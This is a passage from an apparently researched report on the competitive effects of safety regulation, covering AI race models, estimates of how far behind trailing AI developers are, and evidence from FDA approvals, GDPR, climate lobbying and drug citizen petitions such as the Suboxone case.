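Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits throughout the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three equal companies instead compete for a commercial prize. Arriving early makes a company more likely to win but does not guarantee it. A company's odds against a rival depend only on the difference between their arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies those odds by about 1.08, and a year by 2.5.

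With these odds, a firm six months behind a single rival has a 39% chance of winning the prize. If the leader alone stops for four months, the chance rises to 46%. If both firms stop, it stays at 39%, so the prize gives the trailing firm no reason to support a general pause.

The contest also explains why the companies race so fast. In Gan's main calibration, a company accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of these points, the company's disregard for the share of the risk that falls on its rivals for another 0.5, and the contest for the remaining 7.5. Under a shared rule that maximised their joint value, the companies would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points. This split depends on the assumption that racing companies put half their computing power into research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.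 If the assumed chance is 25%, the reduction a company requires falls to 1.7 points.

Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If all three companies adopted the common rule's research level, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If only one did, the others would cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from the common rule.

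The two November papers find different benefits from shared know-how. In *Prizes*, if every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In *Agreements*, copying is partial and the leader keeps its advantage, but the leader can pause for longer because the follower depends on copying. Publication could therefore weaken the race among domestic companies while helping foreign ones catch up. Gan acknowledges that *Prizes* leaves out the effect on foreign companies.

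### How long the real lags are

Researchers usually measure a lag by giving many models the same tests and finding when the leader first matched the trailing firm's newest model. For example, Epoch AI gave Meta's Muse Spark a score of 155.1 when it came out in April 2026. Models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in early February had scored slightly higher, so Meta was about two months behind. The margin of error is wide enough that Muse Spark could have been anywhere from nearly five months behind to ahead. The lag between the two leaders can be close to zero, as it was in late November, when Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch's index.

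In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were three months behind closed models. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months on average. The more recent estimates in its *Open-weight models* are for particular skills, with a lag of about seven months on a visual test of furniture assembly in September 2026 and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Its method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and treats the chance of success as depending on the difference between them. The tests DeepSeek chose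 implied a lag of only two months. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public.

Estimates of the lag can differ even for the same model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall ability was about the same as that of a model from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it four months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks and seven months behind on longer ones. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated a lag of 3.4 months on Artificial Analysis' index.

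The method of calculation can also change the measured gap. *How far behind are open models* measures the time between a closed model passing a score and the first open model passing it, and assigns that whole gap to the new open model. This gives a gap of about 10 months for Kimi K2.5, although the model itself was less far behind. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a 2.7% difference in scores between the best American and Chinese models, from Stanford's AI Index, but gives no gap in months.

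*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July by China's Moonshot AI, ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index after one day of testing. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed well below the newest leading models in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, may explain this uneven result. If so, a pause by the American leaders would also slow their Chinese competitors.

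The published estimates measure how long ago the leader had the trailing firm's present capability, but the effect of a pause depends on how long the trailing firm will take to reach the leader's. In Gan's calibration, the leader had the trailing firm's present capability six months ago, but the trailing firm would take 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. The estimates also mostly leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI's May estimate puts the average open-weight lag at four months. If the closed-model developers alone stopped for that long, the gap would close only if the open-weight developers could keep up their speed without new models to copy.

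## Statistical studies: which firms gain from stricter rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new drugs and high-risk medical devices before companies can sell them. Researchers have found that the first company with a new kind of device tends to wait longer for approval than the companies that follow it, whereas the first drug for a disease tends to get approval faster than later ones. Requiring approval before sale can therefore favour either leaders or followers, depending on how the regulator applies the requirement.

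Most of this research compares the first firm in a market with later ones, or large firms with small ones. Neither a pioneer nor a large firm is necessarily the most capable, so the results apply to leading and trailing firms only by analogy.

### Medical devices: pioneers wait longer

Stern's *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2014) examined FDA approvals of medical devices from 1977 to 2007. The 2017 journal version found that pioneers spent 34% longer in review than later entrants, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies waits of about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for later entrants. Stern estimated the cost of the delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, the delay also equaled 16–21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the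 market to itself.

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* reports that approval times had little to do with how new the technology was, but were noticeably shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. The pioneer apparently has to wait while the regulator works out what evidence to ask for, and later companies benefit from that work. A follower can therefore gain even from a rule worded the same for every firm. A regulator could reduce this advantage by publishing its guidelines earlier, without relaxing the standard.

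Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. The share of financially constrained firms was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers. The cost of delay may have deterred small firms, though they may also have lacked money for the research itself. The pioneer's wait benefits followers but hurts a small firm with a new idea.

### Drug regulation and firm size

In 1962 the United States began requiring drug companies to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how FDA regulation affected companies with large and small research budgets. Research productivity could have fallen for other reasons, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, so Thomas used trends in Britain to estimate what would have happened without the FDA's rules.

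Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest apparently benefited, because weaker competition increased their sales. The fixed cost in the two-firm example had a similar effect. But Britain is an imperfect comparison, because it also tightened its drug rules in the 1960s. If British companies became less productive as a result, Thomas's method would understate the effect of regulation in America.

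Evidence from relaxing a rule supports the same conclusion. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers used FDA records, patents and insurance claims to study what happened after the FDA relaxed its requirements for some medical devices. The number and quality of new technologies increased, especially among smaller and less experienced firms, and more firms entered the market. This is consistent with Stern's result, because a small firm can gain from its competitor's longer wait and still be better off if neither has to wait.

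### Protection without capture

Larger companies have also tended to get faster FDA decisions on their drugs. Stigler advised researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from its actual effects, so many economists have treated such advantages as evidence of capture. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, used a mathematical model to show that this inference can be wrong. In the model, no firm has influenced the regulator, but large and early firms still get faster approvals.

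The regulator in the model gains from approving a useful drug but loses its reputation for protecting the public if the drug turns out to be dangerous. Withdrawing the drug later doesn't restore that reputation. As trial results arrive, the regulator revises its estimate of the danger. It approves the drug when the estimate is low enough that more evidence is no longer worth the delay. More evidence is most valuable when the regulator is very uncertain, so anything that reduces its initial uncertainty tends to shorten the review.

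A company that has submitted many drugs benefits because the regulator already knows how carefully it works. In the model, uncertainty after t months of evidence is

1 / (1/s + t/v)

where s is the uncertainty at the start and v measures how erratic the trial results are. Suppose v is 12, and s is 1 for a drug from an unknown company and 0.5 for one from a familiar company. After 12 months, uncertainty about the unknown company's drug has fallen to 0.5, which is where the familiar company began. Familiarity can even help a company whose safety record is somewhat worse than average, since the regulator at least knows what to expect.

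Early drugs benefit for a different reason. Patients with no treatment press the regulator to approve one, and the model assumes that they stop once a drug works for them. Leaving aside drugs still in development, the political value of approving the next drug is then proportional to

number of patients × its cure rate × share of patients whom earlier drugs have not cured

If 1,000 people have a disease and each drug cures half of those who take it, the first drug helps 500 people, the second 250 and the third 125. A second drug that cured 80% of the remaining 500 would help 400, still fewer than the first, so the regulator would have less reason to hurry even though the drug was better. The history of AIDS drugs roughly fits this account. Political pressure for approvals fell considerably after the FDA approved AZT in 1987, and for some years the agency took longer to approve later drugs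 that were arguably superior.

Influence and familiarity can both produce faster approvals for large firms. If familiarity is the cause, the advantage should shrink when researchers compare companies with similar numbers of past applications. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested this on 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. Familiarity and early entry accounted for as much as 70% of the large firms' advantage, and familiarity alone for 30–55%. The researchers also examined lobbying budgets, ownership and mergers, and found no consistent support for political influence as an explanation.

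That result doesn't rule out influence. Lobbying budgets are a crude measure of it, and familiarity leaves at least 30% of the advantage unexplained. The analysis also treated drugs that the FDA had not approved as still waiting, although many were probably worse drugs. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged this problem but argued that leaving such drugs out, as nearly all earlier academic studies had, would be more misleading.

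*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and others, 2010) examined 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006. Later entrants to a disease market waited longer for approval. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's place in the queue added 3.6 months to the expected review time. Characteristics of the disease explained this pattern much better than characteristics of the company, which counts against capture. But the sample included only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, a weakness the 2004 paper had criticised.

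Pressure from patients may also explain why pioneers do well in drugs and badly in devices. Carpenter's model predicts little advantage for the first product if no organised group demands it. A regulator with no guidelines for the product and no such pressure would have good reason to review it slowly.

### Europe's privacy law

Large firms can gain from a rule even when no regulator decides who may enter the market. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how firms collect and share personal data. It applies to both small and large firms, with fines of up to 4% of a firm's global revenue. Websites typically share visitors' data with many outside vendors, which sell advertising, host videos or measure traffic. A website can reduce its legal risk by using fewer vendors.

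In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 websites used during 2018. Their software visited each site through a connection that made it appear to be in France. One week after the GDPR's enforcement deadline, websites were using 15% fewer vendors, and three-quarters of the fall occurred within two days of the deadline.

Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors. The researchers measured concentration by summing the squares of the vendors' market shares, which gives a higher score to a market with a few large vendors than to one with many small ones. This index rose by 17% in a week. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for the increase, and concentration among all the others fell by about 6%. Overall concentration rose by similar amounts on sites that asked visitors for consent and sites that did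 not, which suggests that websites' choices mattered more than visitors' choices.

The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, according to the later journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*. It partly persisted in advertising, where concentration among vendors rose by 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% above its earlier level in December. The early figures are more reliable than the later ones because vendor use had been growing for years and the researchers had no good comparison group of unaffected websites. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so weak enforcement may partly explain why the effect faded.

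Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices, so the study can't show whether Google and Facebook earned more. Their market share grew, but the market shrank, so their sales could have fallen. The study shows that who gains or loses from a rule can depend on decisions by customers, whom lawmakers may not have considered. A website owner who expects a large vendor to comply more reliably than a small one will prefer the large one, even if the law treats them equally.

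### Which firms lobby for stricter rules

The political scientist Amanda Kennard studied which firms ask for regulation, while the studies above measure what happened to firms. Her 2020 model closely resembles the earlier example of two firms choosing how much to produce. Climate regulation raises both firms' unit costs, but by less for a firm with modern equipment or access to clean electricity. The two-to-one condition again determines whether that firm gains.

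Foreign competition makes the condition harder to meet. If the two firms also compete with a foreign firm that the law doesn't cover, one gains only if the other's cost rises by more than three times as much as its own. An American AI company that competed with uncovered Chinese developers would therefore gain less from burdening an American rival.

Kennard tested the argument on a 2009 bill to limit American greenhouse gas emissions through tradable permits. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it never became law. The aluminium producer Alcoa was among the bill's most vocal supporters, while Noranda, one of its main American competitors, threatened to move to Mexico if the bill passed. Kennard studied 8,216 publicly traded companies and counted a company as a supporter if it had both disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. She estimated the costs to a company's competitors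 from the share of them in areas that relied heavily on coal power or had coal reserves.

Companies whose competitors faced higher costs were more likely to lobby for the bill. The average rate of support was low, and a one-standard-deviation increase in either measure was associated with a rise of about 70% relative to that rate. Kennard cautioned that this is only a correlation. But a company doesn't choose where its competitors are, so this correlation is harder to attribute to its managers' concern about the climate than one with the company's own costs would be.

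A company may also discover after a rule takes effect that it benefits from the rule. In 2004 the electricity company Xcel opposed a Colorado rule requiring more renewable energy. It then found that it could comply easily while its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, struggled. Xcel gained market share, and in 2007 it supported a stricter version.

Such support is far from universal. At one international body that regulates climate policy, high-emitting companies from countries with looser rules lobbied the most, and few companies sought stricter regulation. Kennard's model may explain why. If officials already oppose regulation, a firm that would gain from it has little reason to spend money on lobbying that is unlikely to succeed, while its competitor may keep spending to make sure the officials do not change their minds. Counting the companies that lobby for a rule can therefore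 understate how many would benefit from it.

Companies have also sought stricter rules for their own products. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta had once sold under patent. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit?*, explains that banning an old product removes competitors' cheap copies and leaves more room in the market for the inventor's newer, patented alternatives. The inventor also loses its remaining sales of the old product, so this is an extreme case of accepting a cost to impose a larger one on competitors.

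Perlman analysed changes between 1996 and 2015 in the amount of pesticide residue that American regulators allowed on food. Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019) reports that the companies' financial interests explained a significant part of these changes, even after Perlman accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. Companies also petitioned for stricter limits on their own less profitable products. These petitions are important evidence because they record what the companies requested, whereas a change in the limits could have other causes.

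Perlman's later book, *Regulating Risk* (2023), attributes these results more to manufacturers' private information than to their political power. A manufacturer often knows more about its product's dangers than the regulator does. It can reveal those dangers once its patent has expired, or it can support a system in which regulators periodically review old products and restrict any that no one has shown to be safe. Under that system, the manufacturer can let a product it used to sell fail its review without having to publicise the dangers.

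### Share prices as a measure of who gains

Researchers often can't observe how a rule changes profits, because the effects may take years and many other things happen in the meantime. Share prices offer a shortcut. If investors expect a rule to increase a company's profits, its shares should rise when they learn of it. An event study measures that change, after allowing for what the whole market did:

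abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Researchers use data from an earlier period to estimate a, the share's usual return when the market is flat, and b, how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%.

Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2. If the market falls by 1% on the day of the news, the share should fall by 1.2%. If the share rises by 0.8% instead, the abnormal return is 2%, which is worth $200 million to the shareholders of a $10 billion company. Since any share can move by 2% for unrelated reasons, researchers usually combine many companies or several dates and compare the result with normal day-to-day variation.

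The method measures only the part of a rule's effect that investors didn't already expect. Suppose a rule would add $500 million to a company's value and investors think it has an 80% chance of passing. The share price already reflects $400 million of the gain, so the company's market value rises by only $100 million when the rule passes. If investors were certain the rule would pass, the price wouldn't rise at all. A small abnormal return may therefore mean that the rule has little effect or that investors already expected it to pass.

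Kennard used this method on the 2009 climate bill. American manufacturers' shares did worse than expected on average after the House vote, as one would predict for a costly law. In many industries, however, a minority of companies' shares did better than expected. Some of these companies may have been the winners her theory predicts, but in a large sample some shares will beat expectations by chance. Her lobbying results are stronger evidence because they link a company's support to its competitors' costs.

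An older dispute concerns cotton dust, which can cause lung disease in textile workers. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limit on the dust in 1978, and the Supreme Court upheld the standard in 1981. In 1982, the economists Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick concluded from share prices that textile companies had gained, which Salop and Scheffman's model allows for if newcomers can't enter easily. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, disputed Maloney and McCormick's conclusion after studying how share prices responded to the major events in the standard's development.

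The long history of the standard makes such a dispute hard to settle. Investors learned something from each proposal, revision and court ruling, but how much depended on what they had already expected. A researcher who uses one date may find a gain where another who uses several finds none. An industry average can also hide opposite effects. If companies with modern mills gained and companies with old ones lost, the average could be close to zero even though the rule had changed which companies were profitable.

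No major study from 2025 or 2026 has used this method to test whether an AI safety rule helped or hurt competing developers. One obstacle is that several of these developers belong to much larger companies. If AI models made up 5% of a company's value and a rule made that business worth 10% more, the shares would rise by only 0.5%, which ordinary daily movements could easily hide. SpaceX shares have traded only since June 2026, so researchers have little data on how they usually move. Timing is also a problem, because other news can affect prices before the market has a chance to react. Amodei published his essay on pacing on a Saturday, when American stock exchanges were closed, so Monday's prices also reflected everything else investors had learned over the weekend.

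### Gains, motives and merits

A firm's gain from a rule doesn't show that the firm supported it, let alone why. Google gained market share after the GDPR, but this isn't evidence that it wanted the law. Even when researchers do observe support, as Kennard did, a pattern across thousands of companies can't establish any one company's motives. Alcoa's managers, for example, may have had mixed motives.

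Perlman's evidence comes closer to showing motive, because the companies had sold the same pesticides profitably before asking for stricter limits. But that doesn't mean the limits were mistaken. She could account only for the safety information available to her, and a manufacturer may know of dangers that no one else has recorded. If a company reveals a real danger only after its patent expires, its motive is commercial, but the ban may still be right. The public would then have more reason to complain that the company kept quiet for so long.

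The cotton dust standard is also hard to judge by who gained. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, whom Carpenter quotes, wrote in 1992 that large textile firms stopped seeking changes to the standard once they had complied, presumably because the cost of the equipment kept newcomers out. Yet Viscusi's earlier *Cotton dust regulation* found that the standard had improved workers' health as expected, at a much lower cost than forecast. That cost still far exceeded the estimated value of the improvements, and he thought more efficient methods could have achieved similar results. These objections would be just as strong if large firms had gained nothing from the standard.

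Most statistical studies in this field measure delays, market shares or lobbying, not the harm the rule was supposed to prevent. Rogers is an exception, and found that severe adverse events did not increase when the FDA relaxed its requirements for devices. They fell for mature technologies and where companies faced greater liability. Product standards and the threat of lawsuits seem to have replaced some of the protection that review before sale had provided. This is a reason to doubt that those devices needed the earlier review, whichever companies had benefited from it.

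## Case records from pharmaceuticals

When a company applies to sell a drug in the United States, a competitor can ask the FDA to refuse the application or to require more proof. Both the request and the FDA's answer are usually public, so readers can see what the competitor asked for and whether the FDA agreed with it about the science. Studies of approval times, such as Stern's and Carpenter's, lack this information.

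Most of these requests concern generic drugs, which are copies of a drug already on sale. The maker of a generic can rely on the original company's trials and mainly has to show that its product delivers the same amount of the active ingredient at the same rate. *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016) reports that a brand-name drug loses 45–90% of its market share within a year of a generic's arrival, and that generic prices fall to about a quarter of the brand's price in markets with six or more generics.

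Even a short delay is valuable. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug with American sales of $7.9 billion in 2014. If competition had cut its price by only 10%, delaying that competition for three months would have been worth $198 million.

### Citizen petitions and the 2007 reform

A citizen petition is a written request for the FDA to make, change or withdraw a rule or order, or to take or refrain from some other action. The agency created the procedure in the 1970s to let ordinary people take part in its decisions. Supporters of such procedures hoped wider participation would protect regulators from capture. But anyone may file a petition, including a company whose competitor is waiting for approval.

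Before 2007 the FDA had no firm deadline for answering petitions, and some stayed open for years. According to earlier research that Feldman and colleagues cite, one petition process delayed generic versions of the sleeping pill Ambien by more than three years, at a cost of $3.1 billion.

Congress responded in 2007 by adding section 505(q) to the drug law. It covers petitions that ask the FDA to act on a pending application for a generic drug or for certain other drugs that rely on earlier research. The FDA may not delay an approval because of such a petition unless it decides the delay is necessary to protect public health. The agency originally had 180 days to answer, but Congress cut this to 150 days in 2012. Petitioners must also certify that they did not hold back their concerns, and state when they learned of the problem.

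The reform also lets the FDA dismiss a petition without a full review, but only if the petitioner's main purpose is delay and the petition raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face. A company that wants only to delay a competitor is therefore still entitled to a full review if it has found a real problem. The FDA described this test as "extremely difficult to meet" and had not used it by the end of September 2014.

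In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that if it judged that a petition's main purpose was delay, it would report the matter to Congress and refer it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. The FDA made no such finding in the year to September 2023, according to its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*.

### Who petitions and how often they fail

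Carrier and Minniti examined all 124 petitions that companies and others filed under section 505(q) from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies made up 92% of the petitioners. Of the 109 decisions the FDA had issued on the merits, the researchers counted 100 as denials, or 92%. An earlier study of petitions from 2001 to 2010 found a denial rate of 81%, although it also covered other kinds of petition.

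The petitions most likely to cause delay succeeded least often. Of the 31 decided petitions that were longer than average, only one succeeded. The FDA denied 49 of the 50 petitions that came within six months of the end of a patent or another exclusive right on the brand's drug. In an extreme case, Teva filed eight petitions between 2008 and 2015 against generic versions of its multiple sclerosis drug, Copaxone. Two were more than 130 pages long. The FDA denied all eight, the last on the day it approved a competitor.

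The 92% figure depends partly on how Carrier and Minniti treated mixed rulings, in which the FDA grants one request and denies another. They read all 23 and classed six as essentially granted and 17 as essentially denied. Their nine successful petitions include only three that the FDA granted outright. If every mixed ruling counted as a partial success, about 24% of the decisions would have given the petitioner something. The researchers had good reason not to count them all, because in one case the FDA refused every demand that would have affected competitors and agreed only to consider differences between labels.

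The FDA's own table, which counts mixed rulings separately, shows that of the 265 petitions resolved by September 2023, the agency denied 71%, granted 4% and gave mixed answers to 22%, while petitioners withdrew the rest. The agency often denies a petition without commenting on its substance, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Ninth Annual Report to Congress on 505(q) Citizen Petitions*, so a denial does not always mean that the petitioner was wrong.

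### How much delay petitions cause

The official figures for delay are small. The FDA reported that nine petitions delayed 10 approvals between fiscal years 2008 and 2015. Petitions delayed one more approval, by 28 days, in 2016 and none in 2017, according to a correction in the FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress*. They delayed none of the 841 applications of the relevant kinds that the agency approved in fiscal year 2023.

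Feldman and colleagues studied when companies filed and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They identified 249 petitions from 2000 to 2012 that could have delayed a generic. The number rose from two in 2000 to 28 in 2012. They matched as many as possible to the generic application most directly affected. Of the 158 petitions with a usable approval date, 33 came in the last six months before approval, more than in any other six-month period. After the 2007 reform, 46% came in the last year before approval, even though a generic application took about four years on average. They argue that a company with a real safety concern would usually have raised it sooner.

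This is suggestive, but late filing alone doesn't prove that a petition delayed an approval. Over the whole period, petitions were spread through the review process about as evenly as chance would produce, and the trend towards late filing appeared only after the reform. Part of that trend may have arisen because the reform worked. If a petition that used to hold up an approval for two years now held it up for six months, the same petition, filed at the same stage, would appear much closer to the approval date. Feldman and colleagues recognise this effect, but they also found that generic applications linked to petitions took slightly longer after the reform, so the reform did not obviously improve overall speed.

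The two sets of figures differ mainly because they measure different things. The FDA records a delay only if the generic was otherwise ready for approval when the deadline for answering the petition arrived. If staff spent a month on the petition and so finished reviewing the generic a month late, the official count would show no delay. That count also leaves out petitions filed before the generic company had applied. Feldman and colleagues include some of these, but they count opportunities for delay rather than delays.

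Approvals that coincide with denials are hard to interpret too. Carrier and Minniti found that the FDA approved six generics on the day it rejected a petition against them, and another 17 within a month. The agency may have held back the approvals until it had dealt with the petitions. Or it may have held back the denials until the generics were ready, so that the brand-name company could not challenge a denial in court while its competitor was still off the market. In the second case, the petitions would not have delayed the generics.

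Even a few delays can be expensive. Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) reports an estimate by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, that four baseless petitions cost society $1.9 billion. That total covers a few selected cases, so extrapolating from it to all petitions would greatly overstate the harm.

The law requires the FDA to put section 505(q) petitions ahead of other petitions, including some that raise safety concerns about drugs already on sale. The FDA says it has met its 505(q) deadlines partly by moving staff from other work. A meritless safety petition can therefore make the public less safe by delaying that work, even if it doesn't delay the generic.

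Petitions of this kind have become less common since these studies appeared. The agency received 28 in the 2014 fiscal year and four in 2023. The agency suggests that its 2019 guidance may have helped. That guidance also explained which petitions the law covers, so some of the fall may reflect a change in how petitions are classified rather than in how companies behave.

### Suboxone

Suboxone treats opioid dependence. The British company Reckitt Benckiser sold it in the United States as a tablet, which lost its protection from generic competition in 2009. In 2010 Reckitt introduced a separately patented film that dissolves under the tongue. Pharmacists could not automatically substitute a generic tablet when the prescription was for film. Reckitt therefore stood to keep most of its sales if it could move patients to the film before generic tablets arrived.

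Reckitt largely succeeded in moving patients from Suboxone tablets to its film. Film sales doubled in the year to August 2012 while tablet sales fell by 19%, and by September the film had 70% of the Suboxone market, according to Public Citizen's *Novel Tactics Impede Generic Competition to Suboxone Tablets*. On 25 September Reckitt announced that it would withdraw its tablets because of the danger to children who swallowed them by accident. The same day it petitioned the FDA to require every maker of such drugs to run educational campaigns and use child-resistant packaging, with each dose sealed separately. In a press release carried by BioSpace's *Reckitt Benckiser Plc Attacked Over Plan to Stop Making Suboxone Heroin* (2012), the company said it had just received a new analysis of children's exposure.

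The petition also asked the FDA not to approve any generic version until the agency had decided whether Reckitt had discontinued the tablets for safety reasons (Federal Register notice, 2013). The company had created a possible reason to keep similar products off the market by announcing that it would withdraw its own.

Public Citizen, an advocacy group, wrote that few people disputed that the safety measures would be desirable. But it also reported critics' complaint that Reckitt had obstructed generic companies that had been trying to introduce such measures for months. The FDA had told the generic companies in 2011 to prepare a plan for managing the drug's risks before it would approve their products.

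The FDA denied the petition on 22 February 2013, exactly 150 days after Reckitt filed it. It called the request about discontinued tablets premature because Reckitt was still selling them, but reviewed the safety evidence anyway. Reckitt Benckiser (2013) told investors that the FDA had found the data insufficient to justify the extra measures. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, wrote that withdrawing the tablets was "not necessary for reasons of safety". She added that Reckitt's decision to keep selling them for months seemed to undermine its claim of a serious risk to children, according to a news report preserved by News Sniffer. The FDA also referred Reckitt's conduct to the FTC, as the FTC (2014) later told a court.

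GaBI Online's *FDA approves generic opiate-dependency drugs* (2013) reports that the FDA approved two generic versions the same day. The FDA's annual figures for that fiscal year list one petition that delayed two generics. The agency does not name the drugs in such cases, but the description fits Suboxone. In June 2013 it formally determined that Reckitt had not discontinued the tablets for reasons of safety or effectiveness, and the FDA (2015) repeated that finding in a later notice.

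The legal consequences took another decade. In July 2019 Reckitt agreed to pay $1.4 billion, including $50 million to the FTC, to settle federal criminal and civil claims about the marketing of Suboxone. It denied wrongdoing. A year later Indivior, the former Reckitt division that now sold the drug, agreed to pay $600 million, and one of its subsidiaries pleaded guilty to a felony. In 2023 Indivior agreed to pay $517.5 million to American states, health plans and drug wholesalers, which had accused it of blocking generic competition.

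The guilty plea concerned what employees had told the Massachusetts health programme for people on low incomes, not the petition. They had falsely said that the film had the lowest rate of accidental exposure among children. The settlements are strong evidence that the company used safety claims to sell the film. They don't show that every statement in the petition was false, and the FDA did not need to know the company's motive to find the petition's evidence too weak.

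### Avastin and Lucentis

Safety claims can also protect an expensive product from a cheaper one already in use. Avastin is a cancer drug, and Lucentis treats wet macular degeneration, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The American company Genentech developed both drugs, which work in a similar way. Outside the United States, Novartis sold Lucentis under licence, while Genentech's owner, Roche, sold Avastin. Before Lucentis was available, doctors had begun to inject small doses of Avastin into patients' eyes, although no regulator had authorised that use. Many continued after Lucentis became available because Avastin was far cheaper.

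In February 2014 the Italian competition authority fined Novartis €92 million and Roche about €91 million. It found that the two companies had colluded to exaggerate the risks of using Roche's Avastin in the eye, so that doctors would switch to Novartis's Lucentis. An injection of Lucentis cost about €900 and one of Avastin at most €81. The authority put the extra cost to Italy's health service at €45 million in 2012 alone. Roche stood to gain from the switch because its subsidiary Genentech earned royalties on Lucentis. Novartis also owned a large stake in Roche.

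The evidence on whether Avastin was as safe as Lucentis was mixed. A large American trial found in 2011 that the two drugs preserved eyesight equally well, but that 24% of the Avastin patients had a serious illness during the first year, compared with 19% of the Lucentis patients. The extra illnesses were spread over many conditions with no obvious link to the drug. In 2014 a Cochrane review of nine trials found no significant difference in deaths or serious illness. Preparing Avastin for the eye also carried a risk, because pharmacists had to divide a vial meant for cancer patients into many small doses. In 2011 contaminated syringes caused serious eye infections in Florida.

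The companies appealed, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to apply EU law. In January 2018 the EU court ruled that an authority could treat the drugs as competitors even though Avastin was not authorised for eye disease, if doctors were actually substituting one for the other. The authority also had to consider any decision by health regulators or courts on whether the practice was lawful.

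The court held that two companies' agreement has the purpose of restricting competition if they agree to spread misleading information about one product's side effects, at a time of scientific uncertainty, to reduce its competition with the other product. A competition authority does not have to prove what effect such an agreement had on the market. The companies also could not defend the agreement by pointing to its benefits, because none of them required misleading information.

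EU law made Roche, which held the authorisation for Avastin, responsible for reporting the drug's side effects, but gave Novartis no such duty. The court reasoned that if the two companies had coordinated their messages about Avastin, this could be evidence that they had a purpose other than drug safety. It considered information misleading if its purpose was to confuse the regulator and exaggerate the public's perception of the risk. It left the Italian court to decide whether that had happened, and Italy's highest administrative court upheld the fines in 2019.

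The offence consisted of an agreement between two companies and a misleading message, so the judgment did not make it unlawful for a company to warn about a competitor's product. If Novartis alone had published an accurate account of the trial results, it would have had the same commercial interest but would not have broken this rule.

### A petition that was right

On 31 May 2011 two drug companies, Lehigh Valley Technologies and Glenmark Generics, petitioned the FDA to approve no further products containing only the painkiller oxycodone unless the active ingredient met strict limits on certain impurities that might damage DNA. Lehigh Valley already had approval for an oxycodone product, so the condition would have applied to later applicants.

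The FDA agreed with the main point. According to Carrier and Minniti, it decided that applicants must either meet specific limits on impurities or provide toxicology studies showing that the impurities were not expected to cause cancer or mutations. It said the requirement was "in the interest of public health". But it refused to make competitors match the impurities in the original product, since another manufacturing process might be just as safe. It also refused to require extra stability tests, which it thought were unlikely to yield useful data.

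The companies may not have changed the outcome much, because the FDA had been working to reduce these impurities since 2002 and had already received two petitions about them. Still, dismissing the petition because of who sent it would have meant rejecting a sound requirement. The FDA considered the requests separately, so it could accept the one with scientific support and reject those that would mainly have burdened competitors.

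Even a late petition can have merit. The only successful petition among the 50 late cases concerned impurities in generic Suboxone. The FDA received it in August 2013, six months after rejecting Reckitt's petition about children's safety. The agency essentially agreed that an applicant should provide data showing that the impurities were minimal.

Feldman and colleagues propose a way to consider such claims without rewarding delay. If a competitor raises a concern that applies to every version of a drug, the FDA would review the generic on its normal schedule and apply any new safeguard to all versions later. The brand's product usually stays on sale during the review, which suggests the danger is not urgent. This approach would not suit a defect found only in the generic. They also accept that a company could still use petitions to make a rival spend time and money on replies.

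### Later developers against established sellers

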